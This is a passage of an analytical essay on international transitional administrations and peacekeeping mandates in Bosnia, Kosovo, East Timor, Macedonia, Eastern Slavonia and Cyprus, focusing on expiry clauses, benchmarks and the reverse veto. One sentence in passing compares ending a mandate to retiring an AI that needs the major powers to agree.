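Dismissed officials also applied to the European Court of Human Rights, which declined to hear them in *Berić and Others* in October 2007. It reasoned that the High Representative was exercising powers delegated by the Security Council, so his acts were the UN's, and the court had no jurisdiction over the UN. By the end of that year, no court inside or outside Bosnia would hear an appeal against a dismissal.

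### The planned closure and the 5+2 conditions

In June 2006 the Steering Board decided that the office should prepare to close on 30 June 2007. The plan depended on the board confirming the date early in 2007. By then a package of constitutional reforms had failed in the Bosnian parliament, talks on police reform had stalled, and nobody knew how the dispute over Kosovo's independence from Serbia would affect Bosnian Serbs. The board postponed the closure by a year.

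In February 2008 it gave up on a date and set benchmarks instead, known as "5+2". The five objectives were:

- to divide state property between the central government and the lower levels;
- to do the same for military property;
- to complete the arrangements for Brčko, a small district that both entities had claimed;
- to put the state's finances on a sustainable basis;
- to entrench the rule of law.

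The two conditions were that Bosnia sign an association agreement with the European Union and that the Steering Board judge it to be complying fully with the peace agreement.

Ilanković writes that Bosnia has met none of the items on the list. That seems wrong, because Bosnia signed the EU agreement in June 2008 and the international supervisor in Brčko suspended his work in 2012. The board had also listed a law and two strategies that would demonstrate the rule of law, and Bosnia adopted all three in 2008. But Ilanković is right that "rule of law" is too vague to measure, and the final condition leaves the decision to the board that runs the office.

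The main obstacle is state property, such as forests, barracks and public land that belonged to Yugoslavia or the wartime republic. In 2005 Ashdown banned the authorities from selling or transferring it until they agreed on how to divide it. In 2012 the Constitutional Court ruled that it belonged to the central state. Republika Srpska's leaders, who want the property for their entity, would confirm their loss by voting for a state law that follows the ruling, but they can keep contesting the ruling if they leave the issue open.

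Many Bosniak politicians have a different reason to wait, because they see the office as protection against Serb secession and a compromise over property would bring it closer to closing. Ilanković finds broad nominal support for abolishing the office among all three groups, but they have incompatible ideas of what should come next. Some of the outside powers also benefit from keeping the office open, since it gives them more influence than an embassy would.

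Franz-Lothar Altmann, a German academic, told European Western Balkans that the leading politicians had also become comfortable blaming foreigners for unsolved problems. The benchmarks therefore let several parties effectively veto the office's departure, and each had something to gain from doing so. More precise benchmarks wouldn't have removed this incentive.

### Dodik's conviction

The High Representative's longest dispute has been with Milorad Dodik, the dominant politician in Republika Srpska, who began as a reformer with Western support and later advocated secession. The dispute intensified after August 2021, when Christian Schmidt, a former German minister, became High Representative. Russia and China refused to recognise him because the Security Council had not endorsed his appointment. They had proposed a resolution that would have accepted him for one year and closed the office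 after 31 July 2022, but only they voted for it, and the other 13 members abstained.

Schmidt also used his powers in the Federation. On election night in October 2022, he changed its constitution and the electoral law to make governments easier to form, and in 2023 he briefly suspended parts of the constitution so that a government could take office. Ilanković notes that the American embassy supported the election-night changes but EU officials publicly distanced themselves from them.

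In June 2023 Republika Srpska's parliament passed laws that barred applying the Constitutional Court's decisions and publishing those of the High Representative, Christian Schmidt. Schmidt annulled the laws and amended the criminal code to make defying his decisions a crime. Milorad Dodik, Republika Srpska's president, signed the laws anyway. On 26 February 2025 the State Court sentenced him to a year in prison and banned him from political office for six years. An appeal court upheld the verdict in August. Dodik paid a fine in place of the prison term, and the election commission ended his presidency.

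In this case the High Representative had both given the order and made disobeying it a crime. Unlike the officials of 2004, Dodik got a trial and an appeal before Bosnian judges. But the judges were deciding whether he had defied the order and could not set it aside.

Opinions differ on whether the conviction worked. The Office of the High Representative (OHR, 2025) presented it as proof that attacks on the constitutional order have legal consequences. In October 2025 Republika Srpska's parliament repealed the disputed laws. Ilanković considers the confrontation counterproductive because it exposed how little the state could enforce. Both accounts are complicated by the role of the United States, which lifted its sanctions on Dodik that same month and, according to Security Council Report, had been pursuing discreet diplomacy for months. The retreat may therefore have owed more to a bargain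 with Washington than to the verdict. Dodik still leads his party, which narrowly won the election to replace him.

### An office without a High Representative

On 11 May 2026 the office announced that Schmidt would step down. OHR's *Christian Schmidt concludes his mandate as High Representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026) called this a personal decision, and added that critical reforms were unfinished and the office's work was still essential. Several media reports suggested that the United States had been pressing him to go, and Ilanković describes the reported demand as an ultimatum. The statement also noted that no court had revoked his decisions, but this carries less weight given the 2007 order restricting what the courts could hear.

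When the Security Council debated Bosnia the next day, the American representative said that success meant leaving a successor "with a far more limited set of responsibilities" (United Nations, *Bosnia and Herzegovina Must Choose between Strong Institutions, Stagnation, High Representative Says*). She added that the United States had its own candidates in mind. European members wanted continuity and insisted that the Steering Board would choose the successor.

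The board met in Sarajevo in June but did not agree on a new High Representative, according to Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026). On 30 June it named Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, as acting High Representative from the following day, and aimed to appoint a permanent one by 14 July. It missed that deadline too. Federalna's *Ambasadori UO PIC-a* (2026) reports that the ambassadors agreed on 14 July that Crishock would stay on until they found someone acceptable to all of them.

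The rules for the acting High Representative may be narrower than Article V. Federalna's *PIC imenovao Louisa J. Crishocka za vršioca dužnosti visokog predstavnika za BiH* (2026) reports the board's statement that Crishock would work under its political guidance and protect earlier decisions with the support of its "explicit" authorisations. He may therefore have to ask the board before using the Bonn powers. According to Jutarnji list's *Američki diplomat Crishock* (2026), Crishock said in July that the office would certainly stay and that he was ready to intervene.

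Whatever the rules say, the High Representative has little support. *OHR ostao bez prvog čovjeka, ali pravi problem je mnogo veći* (Šajinović, 2026) said in October that Washington and the Europeans still disagreed, and that without their joint backing even a new High Representative would have no real power. The principal has not taken the Bonn powers away, but its divisions may make them much harder to use.

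The Security Council discussed Bosnia again on 30 October, after a general election on 4 October. Crishock did not attend. His office's report warned that Republika Srpska's policies could lead to the country's de facto dissolution (Sarajevo Times, *Crishock in UN Report*, 2026). Russia demanded that the office close urgently and without further conditions (Klix.ba, *Ruski predstavnik u UN-u*, 2026). Its foreign ministry had already argued in July that the Dayton agreement did not provide for an acting High Representative. The Steering Board met again on 1 and 2 December. When the meeting opened, there was still no successor, and 5+2 was still the condition for closure (Federalna, *Počelo dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a*, 2026).

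### Close it, date it or keep it

Closure also has supporters who lack Russia's obvious interest in weakening Western influence in the Balkans. Petritsch, who used the powers heavily himself, said in November 2025 that the office should close and hand its oversight to the EU. He did not blame Schmidt. He thought the office had been there too long and that Bosnian politics would have an "addiction syndrome" for as long as it stayed. Knaus and Martin had argued something similar 22 years earlier, and the record since then mostly supports them. The 2010s fit their theory less well, because Inzko imposed very little in those years and Bosnian politicians still did not start compromising. Perhaps they expected the powers to be used again, as they were in 2021.

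Sarajevo Times' *EUFOR Mandate in BiH unanimously extended for the next 12 Months* (2026) reports that in October Britain's ambassador argued that Bosnia had made progress on 5+2 but had not met the conditions, and that the High Representative was essential to protect the peace agreement until it did. Altmann fears that closing the office now would encourage separatists and that the country could fall apart. The office's own warnings deserve some caution, since it is reporting on whether it is still needed. But there is other evidence of the danger. In February 2026 Bosnia's foreign minister sent the Security Council a lobbying contract in which Republika Srpska's authorities named independence as their ultimate goal.

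This position's weakness is that it has no way to end. If the conditions were unmet after 18 years partly because people benefit from leaving them unmet, waiting longer is unlikely to help. On 2 December Crishock was still urging parliament to pass a state property law, which he called the only comprehensive solution for blocked investment projects (in Dnevnik.ba's *Crishock* (2026)). The projects are blocked partly because of a ban the office imposed in 2005.

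The aim of a fixed closing date would be to change those incentives. Christopher Geidt, a member of the British House of Lords who knows Bosnia well, has proposed a middle course between closing the office immediately and keeping it indefinitely. In Sarajevo Times' *Bosnia and Herzegovina before the UN Security Council on October 30* (2026), he suggests reconvening the Peace Implementation Council and using the existing machinery one last time to make that machinery unnecessary. If a fixed date were added, Bosniak parties could no longer keep the office open by refusing a compromise, and Serb leaders would lose a convenient opponent. The plan for 2007 was not a fair test of this, because the board had to confirm the date and could move it, a choice Italy did not have in Somaliland.

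If a date were set, secessionists would also know how long they had to wait. The Steering Board could reduce that risk by first ending the power to impose laws and dismiss officials, while keeping an office that monitors and reports, which is roughly the job in the original Annex 10. The EU's peacekeeping force could stay as a deterrent. On 30 October the Security Council unanimously renewed the force's mandate for another 12 months. But that mandate, unlike the High Representative's, expires unless renewed, so Russia could end the Council's authorisation by vetoing a renewal in any later year.

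## Kosovo and East Timor: the same powers, different endings

Bosnia's High Representative had to stretch his mandate before he could make laws. In 1999 the UN took that power openly in Kosovo and East Timor, and set out its authority in nearly the same words for both. East Timor became independent in May 2002, and the UN administration there ended the same day. The mission in Kosovo was still open in late 2026, although it had stopped governing long before.

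### One official with all the powers

In 1999, Kosovo was a mostly Albanian province of Serbia, which was then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. NATO bombed Yugoslavia from March to June that year to stop the government's campaign against Kosovo's Albanians. When Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces, UN Security Council resolution 1244, *S/RES/1244 (1999)*, authorised a NATO-led force and a civilian administration, the UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK). UNMIK was to perform "basic civilian administrative functions where and as long as required", keep order and build institutions for self-government.

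Resolution 1244 does not mention legislative power. On 25 July, UNMIK's *Regulation No. 1999/1 on the Authority of the Interim Administration in Kosovo* (1999) vested "all legislative and executive authority" in the mission, along with control of the courts, to be exercised by one person, the Secretary-General's Special Representative. Bernard Kouchner, who held that post and signed the regulation, could appoint or remove anyone in the civil administration, including judges. The intervener was again interpreting its own mandate, though with more justification than in Bosnia. The Yugoslav state had withdrawn, somebody had to make rules, and the Secretary-General had told the Council two weeks earlier that he read the resolution this way.

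In East Timor the Security Council granted the powers itself. Indonesia had occupied the former Portuguese colony since 1975. In August 1999 the East Timorese voted for independence, and militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed more than a thousand of them and burned much of the territory. An Australian-led force restored order. In October, *Security Council resolution 1272 (1999) on the situation in East Timor* created the UN Transitional Administration in East Timor (UNTAET). The Council empowered UNTAET to exercise all legislative and executive authority, and welcomed the plan for a single administrator who could enact, suspend or repeal laws.

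UNTAET's *Regulation No. 1999/1* (1999) followed the Kosovo text closely. The administrator who signed it, Sergio Vieira de Mello, had run UNMIK for its first few weeks. His version added a duty to "consult and cooperate closely" with East Timorese representatives, abolished the death penalty, and set aside six Indonesian laws on subjects such as subversion and national security. Kondoch's *The United Nations Administration of East Timor* describes the two missions as unprecedented in UN peacekeeping for the range of their responsibilities.

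An early dispute in Kosovo showed what these powers meant in practice. Kouchner's first regulation kept the laws in force before 24 March 1999, the day the bombing began. These included laws Serbia had imposed after ending Kosovo's autonomy in 1989, which many Albanian judges refused to apply. IWPR's *Justice Delayed In Kosovo* traces the poor relations between local jurists and the mission to this decision. In December, UNMIK's *Regulation No. 1999/24 on the Law Applicable in Kosovo* (1999) restored the law of March 1989 and ranked the Special Representative's own regulations above it. The judges had a good case and the mission listened, but one official had twice chosen the legal system for about two million people without a vote.

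### Checks that could only advise

Nobody could sue UNMIK in Kosovo's courts, because a regulation of August 2000 made the mission immune. The European Court of Human Rights decided in 2007, a few months before its similar ruling on Bosnia, that it had no jurisdiction over what the UN did in Kosovo.

In June 2000, UNMIK created an ombudsperson to investigate complaints about abuse of authority, with the power to recommend changes but not to order them. The first ombudsperson, the Polish human rights lawyer Marek Nowicki, criticised the mission severely. One of his main criticisms was that Special Representatives used executive orders to keep suspects in custody after judges had ordered their release. Nowicki concluded that this violated the European Convention on Human Rights because the detainees could not challenge the orders in court. UNMIK responded with a review commission, but the Special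 Representative appointed its members and it lasted only a few months.

In 2006 UNMIK turned the ombudsperson's office into a local institution and removed the mission from its jurisdiction. A new Human Rights Advisory Panel of three international lawyers was supposed to take over complaints against UNMIK, but it could only advise, and it did not start work until late 2007. In 2009 UNMIK set a deadline of March 2010 for new complaints, although the mission itself had no closing date.

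The panel's best-known case involved about 600 members of the Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian minorities who had lost their homes in 1999. UNMIK housed them in camps on land contaminated with lead, where some stayed for more than ten years. In 2016 the panel found that UNMIK had violated their rights, and recommended an apology and compensation. The UN expressed regret and set up a voluntary trust fund for community projects, but did not compensate the victims.

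Both bodies did useful work by establishing facts that the mission would have preferred to leave alone. But UNMIK had created them by regulation and could limit them by regulation, and it did so when their work became inconvenient.

### An end state that Indonesia had accepted

The formal checks in East Timor were no stronger than in Kosovo. Jarat Chopra, a UN official who resigned from UNTAET in 2000, compared Vieira de Mello's position to that of an absolute monarch. East Timorese leaders complained that foreigners consulted them without sharing any power. But everyone knew what the administration was for, which gave the East Timorese a great advantage over the people of Kosovo. Resolution 1272 described "a process of transition under the authority of the United Nations towards independence". Indonesia's highest assembly had accepted the referendum result six days before the Council voted.

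UNTAET was not ready to hand over power when its first term ended on 31 January 2001, and the Council extended the mandate twice. UNTAET gave up power in stages. Vieira de Mello formed a cabinet in July 2000 with equal numbers of East Timorese and foreigners. Voters elected an assembly in August 2001, the assembly adopted a constitution the following March, and the independence leader Xanana Gusmão won the presidency in April. The country became independent on 20 May 2002.

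The UN's original end date in East Timor slipped by almost 16 months, whereas Italy's deadline in Somaliland was firm. The UN administration ended mainly because independence was the agreed goal. Critics could judge each stage by whether it brought independence closer, and the people who would take over had good reason to hurry the UN along.

Under UNTAET's first regulation, the mission's rules were to last until the administrator repealed them or East Timor's democratic institutions replaced them. Under UNMIK's first regulation, its rules for Kosovo were to last until the mission repealed them or institutions "established under a political settlement" replaced them, but no such settlement existed.

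### "Standards before status"

Resolution 1244 left Kosovo's future open. It reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity and promised Kosovo "substantial autonomy" within Yugoslavia pending a final settlement. It also gave UNMIK the job of facilitating a political process to determine the territory's status, but set no date and did not specify what would happen if the talks failed. Better drafting could hardly have settled the question. Russia would have vetoed a resolution that promised independence, and one that promised permanent Serbian sovereignty would have set most of Kosovo's people against the mission.

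In April 2002 Michael Steiner, then head of UNMIK, gave the Council a set of benchmarks under the slogan "standards before status". Kosovo had to make progress in eight areas before anyone would discuss its future:

- democratic institutions
- the rule of law
- freedom of movement
- the return of displaced people and the rights of minorities
- the economy
- property rights
- dialogue with Belgrade
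- the Kosovo Protection Corps, a civil emergency body that had absorbed many former guerrillas

The policy had a reasonable aim, because Kosovo's Albanian leaders wanted independence and might protect the Serb minority to get it. But local politicians could not meet the standards alone. UNMIK still controlled much of the police and the courts, and the return of Serbs depended partly on Belgrade. A plan for meeting the standards, published in March 2004, was more than 100 pages long. As with Bosnia's 5+2 conditions, almost anyone who wanted to delay the next step could find an unmet condition.

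That same month, Albanian crowds attacked Serbs and other minorities across Kosovo. The riots killed 19 people, drove about 4,000 from their homes and damaged more than 30 Serbian Orthodox churches and monasteries. The Secretary-General asked Kai Eide, a Norwegian diplomat, to review the "standards before status" policy, and Eide recommended dropping it in its existing form. In 2005 he found progress on the standards uneven but advised starting talks on status, arguing that there would never be a good moment and that further delay carried risks.

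His advice was probably right, but the order of events set a bad precedent. The benchmarks were supposed to reward good government, yet the strongest push towards status talks came after a riot.

The talks failed. In March 2007 the UN's mediator, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, recommended independence under international supervision, but Russia blocked the plan in the Council. Kosovo's assembly declared independence on 17 February 2008 without the UN's approval. In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised, by ten votes to four, that the declaration had not violated international law. It reasoned in part that resolution 1244 did not settle Kosovo's final status or reserve that decision for the Council. More than 100 states now recognise Kosovo, but Serbia, Russia and China do not.

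Kosovo's new constitution left UNMIK no governing role, and an EU mission took over much of its work on policing and justice. In June 2008 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon announced that he would "reconfigure" UNMIK, which meant shrinking it. He did this without a new resolution because the Council could not have agreed on one. An intervener can therefore use a broad reading of its mandate to do less as well as more. The mandate did not change, and on paper UNMIK still has the authority it claimed in 1999.

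### The reverse veto

Paragraph 19 of resolution 1244 established the mission for 12 months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". The mission therefore continues by default despite the 12-month term, and any permanent member can use the reverse veto to block a decision to end it.

The American legal scholar David Caron described the reverse veto in 1993, soon after the Council had imposed sanctions on Iraq with no end date. One permanent member could veto ending such a measure, even if every other member wanted to end it. Besides time limits, he suggested that a resolution could set its own voting rule for termination, so that a single member could not block it.

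Western governments had a motive for leaving an expiry clause out of resolution 1244. Less than four months earlier, China had vetoed the renewal of a UN mission in neighbouring Macedonia, and Russia had opposed NATO's war. If UNMIK had needed annual renewal, either country could have closed it within a year by vetoing the renewal. The open-ended wording prevented this, but it now also allows Russia and China to keep the mission open although the United States wants it closed.

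The United States has wanted to close UNMIK for years. By 2020, American diplomats were arguing, in a statement UNMIK circulated, that the mission had "achieved its original mandate" and that ordinary UN agencies could take over its work. They called for its closure again in October 2026. Britain asked for a strategic review of the mission's role, tasks and funding, while France and China wanted it to continue (Sufaj, 2026, *Përplasje mes fuqive të mëdha në OKB për Kosovën*). Russia wanted it strengthened (*Sednica SB UN o Kosovu*, 2026).

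Each of these countries has its reasons. Serbia regards UNMIK as a sign that Kosovo's status is still unsettled, and its foreign minister told the Council in April that the mission was a key guarantee of Serbs' rights (Tanjug's *Djuric*, 2026). Russia backs Serbia. According to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), France ties the mandate to better relations between Serbia and Kosovo, and Russia opposes any change in UNMIK's mandate or budget. The budget is the best opportunity for UNMIK's opponents, because the General Assembly decides it and no country has a veto there. They may be able to cut the mission's funding severely even though they cannot close it.

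Peter Due, who became head of UNMIK in January 2026, had worked in Pristina, Kosovo's capital, in 1999 and 2000. In *Security Council Briefing on UNMIK* (Due 2026), he told the Council that the region had made remarkable progress since then but still faced significant challenges. Both points are fair. Because resolution 1244 has no test for when the mission's work is finished, those who want the mission to end can cite the progress, and those who want it to continue can cite the challenges.

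### The mission China ended

The UN Preventive Deployment Force (UNPREDEP) in Macedonia had a much smaller job. In early 1999, its roughly 1,050 troops watched the borders with Albania and Yugoslavia, reported threats and deterred attacks by their presence. Its mandate was due to expire on 28 February, and Macedonia's government, the Secretary-General and most of the Council wanted to extend it by six months.

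The United Nations' *Draft Resolution Supported by 13 Members; China Votes Against; Russian Federation Abstains* (1999) records the meeting of 25 February at which China vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Macedonia. China's representative argued that Macedonia was stable, that the mission had met its original goals and that the UN should spend its limited money elsewhere, especially in Africa. Before the vote, Macedonia's representative warned that a new Balkan war was a real possibility. He noted that only one member opposed the extension and attributed this to "bilateral considerations", meaning the diplomatic ties Macedonia had established with Taiwan a few weeks earlier. The Washington Times (2001) reported that China had warned Macedonia in advance that it might veto the extension.

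The timing makes Taiwan a far better explanation than the one China gave, though China's stated case had some substance. Its ambassador argued that peacekeeping operations "should not be open-ended" (IPS, 1999), and by 1999 UNPREDEP, whose core task was narrow, was also involved in programmes on good governance and institution-building. But China has since supported UNMIK, whose mandate has no end date.

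NATO started bombing Yugoslavia 24 days after UNPREDEP's mandate ended, and hundreds of thousands of refugees crossed into Macedonia. The war did not spread there that year, but in 2001 ethnic Albanian rebels fought the Macedonian army for several months. If UNPREDEP had stayed, it might have given earlier warning, but it probably could not have prevented the fighting, since it had no authority to stop and search traffic across the border, and NATO already had troops in the country.

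### Five vetoes and a 20 per cent chance

A simple calculation shows how much the default matters. Ignoring the elected members, suppose that each of the five permanent members independently has a 20 per cent chance of wanting a mission to stop, and always votes accordingly.

A mission that needs renewal continues after a vote only if none of the five wants to stop it, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. An open-ended mission ends only if all five want to stop it, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. If each vote were independent of the others, the renewable mission would usually end at its first or second vote, while the open-ended one would last an average of 3,125 votes.

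Caron's idea of a special voting rule would fall in between. If any three of the five could end an open-ended mission, the chance of it ending at each vote would be about 6 per cent.

The independence assumption leaves out a great deal. Permanent members respond to the same events, so if a war has plainly ended, several of them will probably want to leave at once. In the extreme case, all five always agree:

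| Rule | Chance of ending at one vote, independent views | Chance of ending at one vote, identical views |
|---|---|---|
| Mission needs renewal | 67% | 20% |
| Any three members can end it | 6% | 20% |
| All five must agree to end it | 0.03% | 20% |

The voting rule therefore matters most when the powers disagree. Their views also persist, so another vote on UNMIK next year would not be independent of the last one. Members also bargain. Russia, for example, wanted UNPREDEP to concentrate on monitoring the arms embargo, and abstained when the draft did not reflect this. Using a veto harms a government diplomatically, so one that would like a mission to end often lets it continue. The Council renews most peacekeeping missions that come up for a vote, far more than the 33 per cent in the example.

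The calculation also doesn't show whether a mandate should expire or continue by default. An expiry clause let China end a useful mission over an unrelated quarrel, while an open-ended mandate lets Russia preserve one that has lost most of its functions. The choice depends on whether losing the intervener too soon would be worse than being unable to remove it. The same question arises for any AI whose retirement requires the major powers to agree.

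### East Timor's breakdown in 2006

After the UN stopped governing East Timor in May 2002, it kept a smaller mission there, with troops and police, to support the new state. In early 2005 Secretary-General Kofi Annan recommended keeping a reduced version, including a small security force, for another year. The United States and Australia thought the country no longer needed peacekeepers, and that May the Security Council replaced the mission with a political office that had no troops.

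The breakdown began less than a year later, in March 2006, when the government dismissed nearly 600 soldiers, about 40 per cent of the army. They had gone on strike over alleged discrimination against people from the west of the country. A protest in the capital, Dili, turned violent in April. By late May, soldiers and police were fighting each other, and on 25 May soldiers shot dead eight unarmed police officers whom UN staff were escorting to safety. A UN commission of inquiry put the death toll at up to 38. About 150,000 people fled their homes.

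The government asked Australia, Malaysia, New Zealand and Portugal for troops, and Prime Minister Mari Alkatiri resigned in June. In August the Council created another mission, with up to 1,608 police officers, which took over policing until the national force could resume it.

Many people concluded that the UN had left too early. The strongest evidence is that Annan had asked for more time and that the police collapsed almost as soon as they were on their own. A small force might have stopped the April riot from turning into a battle between two armed services. But this argument is mainly about the 2005 troop withdrawal, and it doesn't show that the UN should have governed East Timor beyond 2002.

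Other critics think the problem was what UNTAET built. It created the army in 2001 largely from former guerrillas, and recruited some police officers who had served under Indonesia. It left the two forces as rivals with weak civilian control over either, and more years of the same policy might not have helped. Timorese leaders made these problems worse, and a court later convicted the interior minister, Rogério Lobato, over the distribution of police weapons to civilians.

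Kosovo also gives reason to doubt that staying longer would have been enough. When the riots broke out in March 2004, UNMIK was still in charge and about 17,000 NATO-led troops were in the territory. They failed to prevent the violence, although it could have been much worse without them.

The UN returned to East Timor on very different terms from its first arrival. An elected government had asked it to come, and its police could enforce the country's laws but not write them. Gunmen wounded the president, José Ramos-Horta, in 2008, while the mission was there. The country held peaceful elections in 2012, and the mission closed on 31 December that year.

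## Eastern Slavonia, Cyprus and Lebanon: narrow tasks that ended and narrow tasks that lasted

The UN administration in East Timor ended mainly because everyone knew that independence was the goal. The UN had an equally clear goal in Eastern Slavonia, a strip of Croatia along the Danube, and reached it exactly two years after the Security Council created the mission. UN forces in Cyprus and Lebanon have had far fewer powers but have lasted much longer. The Council first authorised the Cyprus force for three months in 1964 and the Lebanon force for six months in 1978, and both were still in place at the start of December 2026.

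### Eastern Slavonia, 1996–98

Serb forces backed by the Yugoslav army captured Eastern Slavonia in 1991, destroyed much of the city of Vukovar and drove out most of the region's Croats. In 1995 Croatia retook nearly all the other land that rebel Serbs held, and more than 150,000 Serbs fled. Only Eastern Slavonia remained under rebel Serb control, and its leaders could see that the Croatian army might attack it next. Belgrade, which had supported them in 1991, was now negotiating an end to the wider war.

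On 12 November 1995 the local Serb leaders signed the Basic Agreement with the Croatian government. In it they asked the Security Council to set up a transitional administration for 12 months, with up to 12 more if either party requested them. The Council did so on 15 January 1996. In the same resolution, according to the United Nations' *Brief Chronology*, it reaffirmed that the region was an integral part of Croatia. The Serbs could still bargain over schools, local elections and military service, but sovereignty was no longer in question, unlike in Kosovo three years later.

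The mission, UNTAES, had an authorised strength of 5,000 troops (United Nations' *Introduction to UNTAES*). The Secretary-General had wanted about 9,300 combat troops, but 5,000 still came to about one soldier for every 30 of the region's roughly 150,000 residents. UNOSOM II, even at its planned strength, would have had about one for every 250 Somalis. The troops in Eastern Slavonia also had tanks and could call on NATO aircraft. Jacques Klein, the American who ran the mission, had authority over both its soldiers and its civilians (United Nations, 1996), while Bosnia's High Representative did not control the troops there.

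The mission took its main steps in this order:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 May 1996 | The UN force completes its deployment |
| 21 May to 20 June 1996 | Serb units disband or withdraw, and their heavy weapons leave the region |
| Mid-1996 | Serb and Croat officers begin serving in a joint police force under UN supervision |
| April 1997 | Residents and displaced people vote in local elections |
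| Second half of 1997 | The UN gradually passes its powers to Croatia |
| 15 January 1998 | The mission ends |

The order mattered because each step made the next one less frightening. The 30 days for demilitarisation began only when the UN troops had arrived, so the Serbs did not have to disarm without protection. In January 1997 the Croatian government promised them seats in local government, their own schooling and a two-year exemption from military service. They then elected local representatives before Croatia took over, and a new Serb party won control of 11 of the 28 municipalities.

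Klein could delay the transfer of powers if Croatia broke its promises, but not for long, because the Basic Agreement allowed only one optional extra year after the first. The Council used all of it, extending the mandate in November 1996 and again in July 1997. In December 1997 it created a group of 180 police monitors to follow the mission, for what the United Nations' *Recent Developments* (1997) describes as "a single period". They left in October 1998, and the OSCE, a European security organisation, took over the monitoring.

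UNTAES had broad powers, though its mandate was narrow in other respects. It ran the police, supervised public services and arrested a former mayor of Vukovar whom the UN war crimes tribunal had charged. But these powers served an agreed purpose, and an already functioning government was impatient to take over.

### The Serbs who left

The United Nations concluded that the mission had achieved its main objective of peacefully reintegrating the region into Croatia. Critics reply that it reintegrated the land more successfully than the people. Tens of thousands of Serbs left during the transition and the first years after it. Many had come to the region as refugees from other parts of Croatia, and now faced the return of Croats whose houses they were living in. Others left because of harassment, a lack of work or fear of prosecution. By June 1998, only a small international presence remained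 in the region, and Croatia held all executive power (Oberg 1998). Decades later, many Serb and Croat children in Vukovar still attended separate classes.

A longer mission might have slowed the Serbs' departure by making Croatia prove it would treat them fairly. But it would also have given Serb leaders a reason to keep hoping the region might never return to Croatia, and kept displaced Croats out of their homes longer. The UN did well by the most relevant comparison, the Serb-held areas Croatia took by force in 1995, where most of the population fled within days and soldiers killed hundreds of those who stayed.

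The mission also had an easier job than its record suggests. The Serbs had effectively lost the war before the mission arrived, and they accepted the outcome because the alternative was a Croatian attack. A two-year limit would have been much harder to keep if either side had thought it could win by waiting.

### Aouzou and Bunia

Two other missions ended on time, and both had even narrower jobs. The Aouzou Strip is a desert area on the border between Chad and Libya, which had fought over it for years. In February 1994 the International Court of Justice awarded it to Chad, and Libya agreed to withdraw by 30 May. The Security Council sent nine military observers and six civilian staff to observe the withdrawal for up to 40 days. Both governments certified the withdrawal on 30 May, and the Council closed the mission two weeks later. The observers had to verify one physical fact that both parties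 wanted confirmed, so they had little to interpret.

The European Union's operation in Bunia had a more dangerous task. In May 2003 Ugandan troops left Bunia, a town in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and rival militias fought for control of it. The roughly 700 UN soldiers there could not stop the killing. The Council authorised an emergency force to secure the town, its airport and its camps for displaced people until 1 September. The EU sent about 1,800 troops, most of them French. They restored order in Bunia and handed over to the UN on that date.

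The limits left civilians in the surrounding countryside outside the EU force's protection, and militias continued to kill them. The EU could leave on time only because the UN was sending a larger brigade with a stronger mandate, and that UN mission stayed in the Congo for more than 20 years. The American-led force in Somalia had also kept its job small by leaving the rest to a UN successor, but the handover in Bunia went much better.

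### Cyprus: three months, renewed since 1964

Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960 under a constitution that divided power between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. The arrangement broke down in December 1963, and the two communities began fighting. On 4 March 1964 the Security Council recommended a UN force for three months. The force was to use its "best efforts" to prevent more fighting and, as necessary, to help restore law and order and bring about "a return to normal conditions". Preventing fighting is a fairly narrow task, but a return to normal conditions required a political settlement that the force had no power to make.

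The force helped contain local clashes for ten years. In July 1974 officers backed by the military government in Greece overthrew the president of Cyprus, and Turkey invaded. The peacekeepers could not stop the coup or the invasion. By the ceasefire in August, Turkey held more than a third of the island. The UN force has since patrolled a buffer zone about 180 kilometres long, where it reports violations, settles arguments over positions and arranges for farmers to work their land. Its job changed a great deal in 1974, but the force did not take on governing the island. It has shrunk from more than 6,000 people at its peak to fewer than 1,000.

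Clashes along the line have killed very few people since 1974. The two sides have not reached a settlement, so "normal conditions" have not returned and the Council keeps renewing the mandate. It did so every three months at first, then usually every six months, and more recently once a year.

### Why renewal becomes routine

Renewing a quiet mission is mostly paperwork, even though expiry clauses are supposed to make the principal reconsider. The host government asks for an extension, the Secretary-General recommends it and the Council votes for it. The Council's 2025 resolution on Lebanon mentions the two usual letters, one from the foreign minister and one from the Secretary-General two weeks later (UN Security Council's *Security Council Extends UNIFIL's Mandate* (2025)).

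Governments have sensible reasons to renew a peacekeeping mission. If the front is calm, the peacekeepers may be the cause, and the only way to find out is to remove them. Egypt asked the UN to withdraw its force from the border with Israel in May 1967, and war broke out less than three weeks later. The peacekeepers probably could not have prevented that war, but governments remember that it followed their withdrawal. A government that votes to extend a mission pays a small, predictable share of the bill, but if it closes the mission and fighting resumes, others will blame it for the war.

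Comparing costs also supports caution about ending either force. The World Bank put the damage and economic losses from Lebanon's war of 2023–24 at $14 billion. If a new war in either country would cost that much, the Cyprus force, at roughly $55 million a year, would pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of war by 0.4 percentage points. The Lebanon force, at roughly $500 million a year, would need to reduce it by about 3.6 points. Nobody can measure an effect as small as 0.4 points, so a cautious government will never have conclusive evidence that it should stop renewing the Cyprus force. The calculation understates the case for renewal by leaving out the lives a war would take, but it also leaves out any harm the peacekeepers do by delaying a settlement.

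### Does calm prevent a settlement?

In his 1999 essay *Give War a Chance*, the strategist Edward Luttwak argued that ceasefires and peacekeepers stop wars before exhaustion or defeat can produce a lasting peace, and give the armies time to recover. A milder version of the argument seems more plausible for Cyprus. If the ceasefire line is quiet and foreigners manage it, politicians on both sides can reject painful compromises with little consequence.

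Some statistical evidence supports each side. Michael Greig and Paul Diehl found in 2005 that negotiation and mediation were less common, and less successful, where peacekeepers were present. Virginia Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) found that peacekeepers reduced the risk of another war by more than half. These findings can both be true. But peacekeepers tend to go to the hardest conflicts, which makes Fortna's result more impressive and would make settlements rarer even if the peacekeepers did nothing to discourage them.

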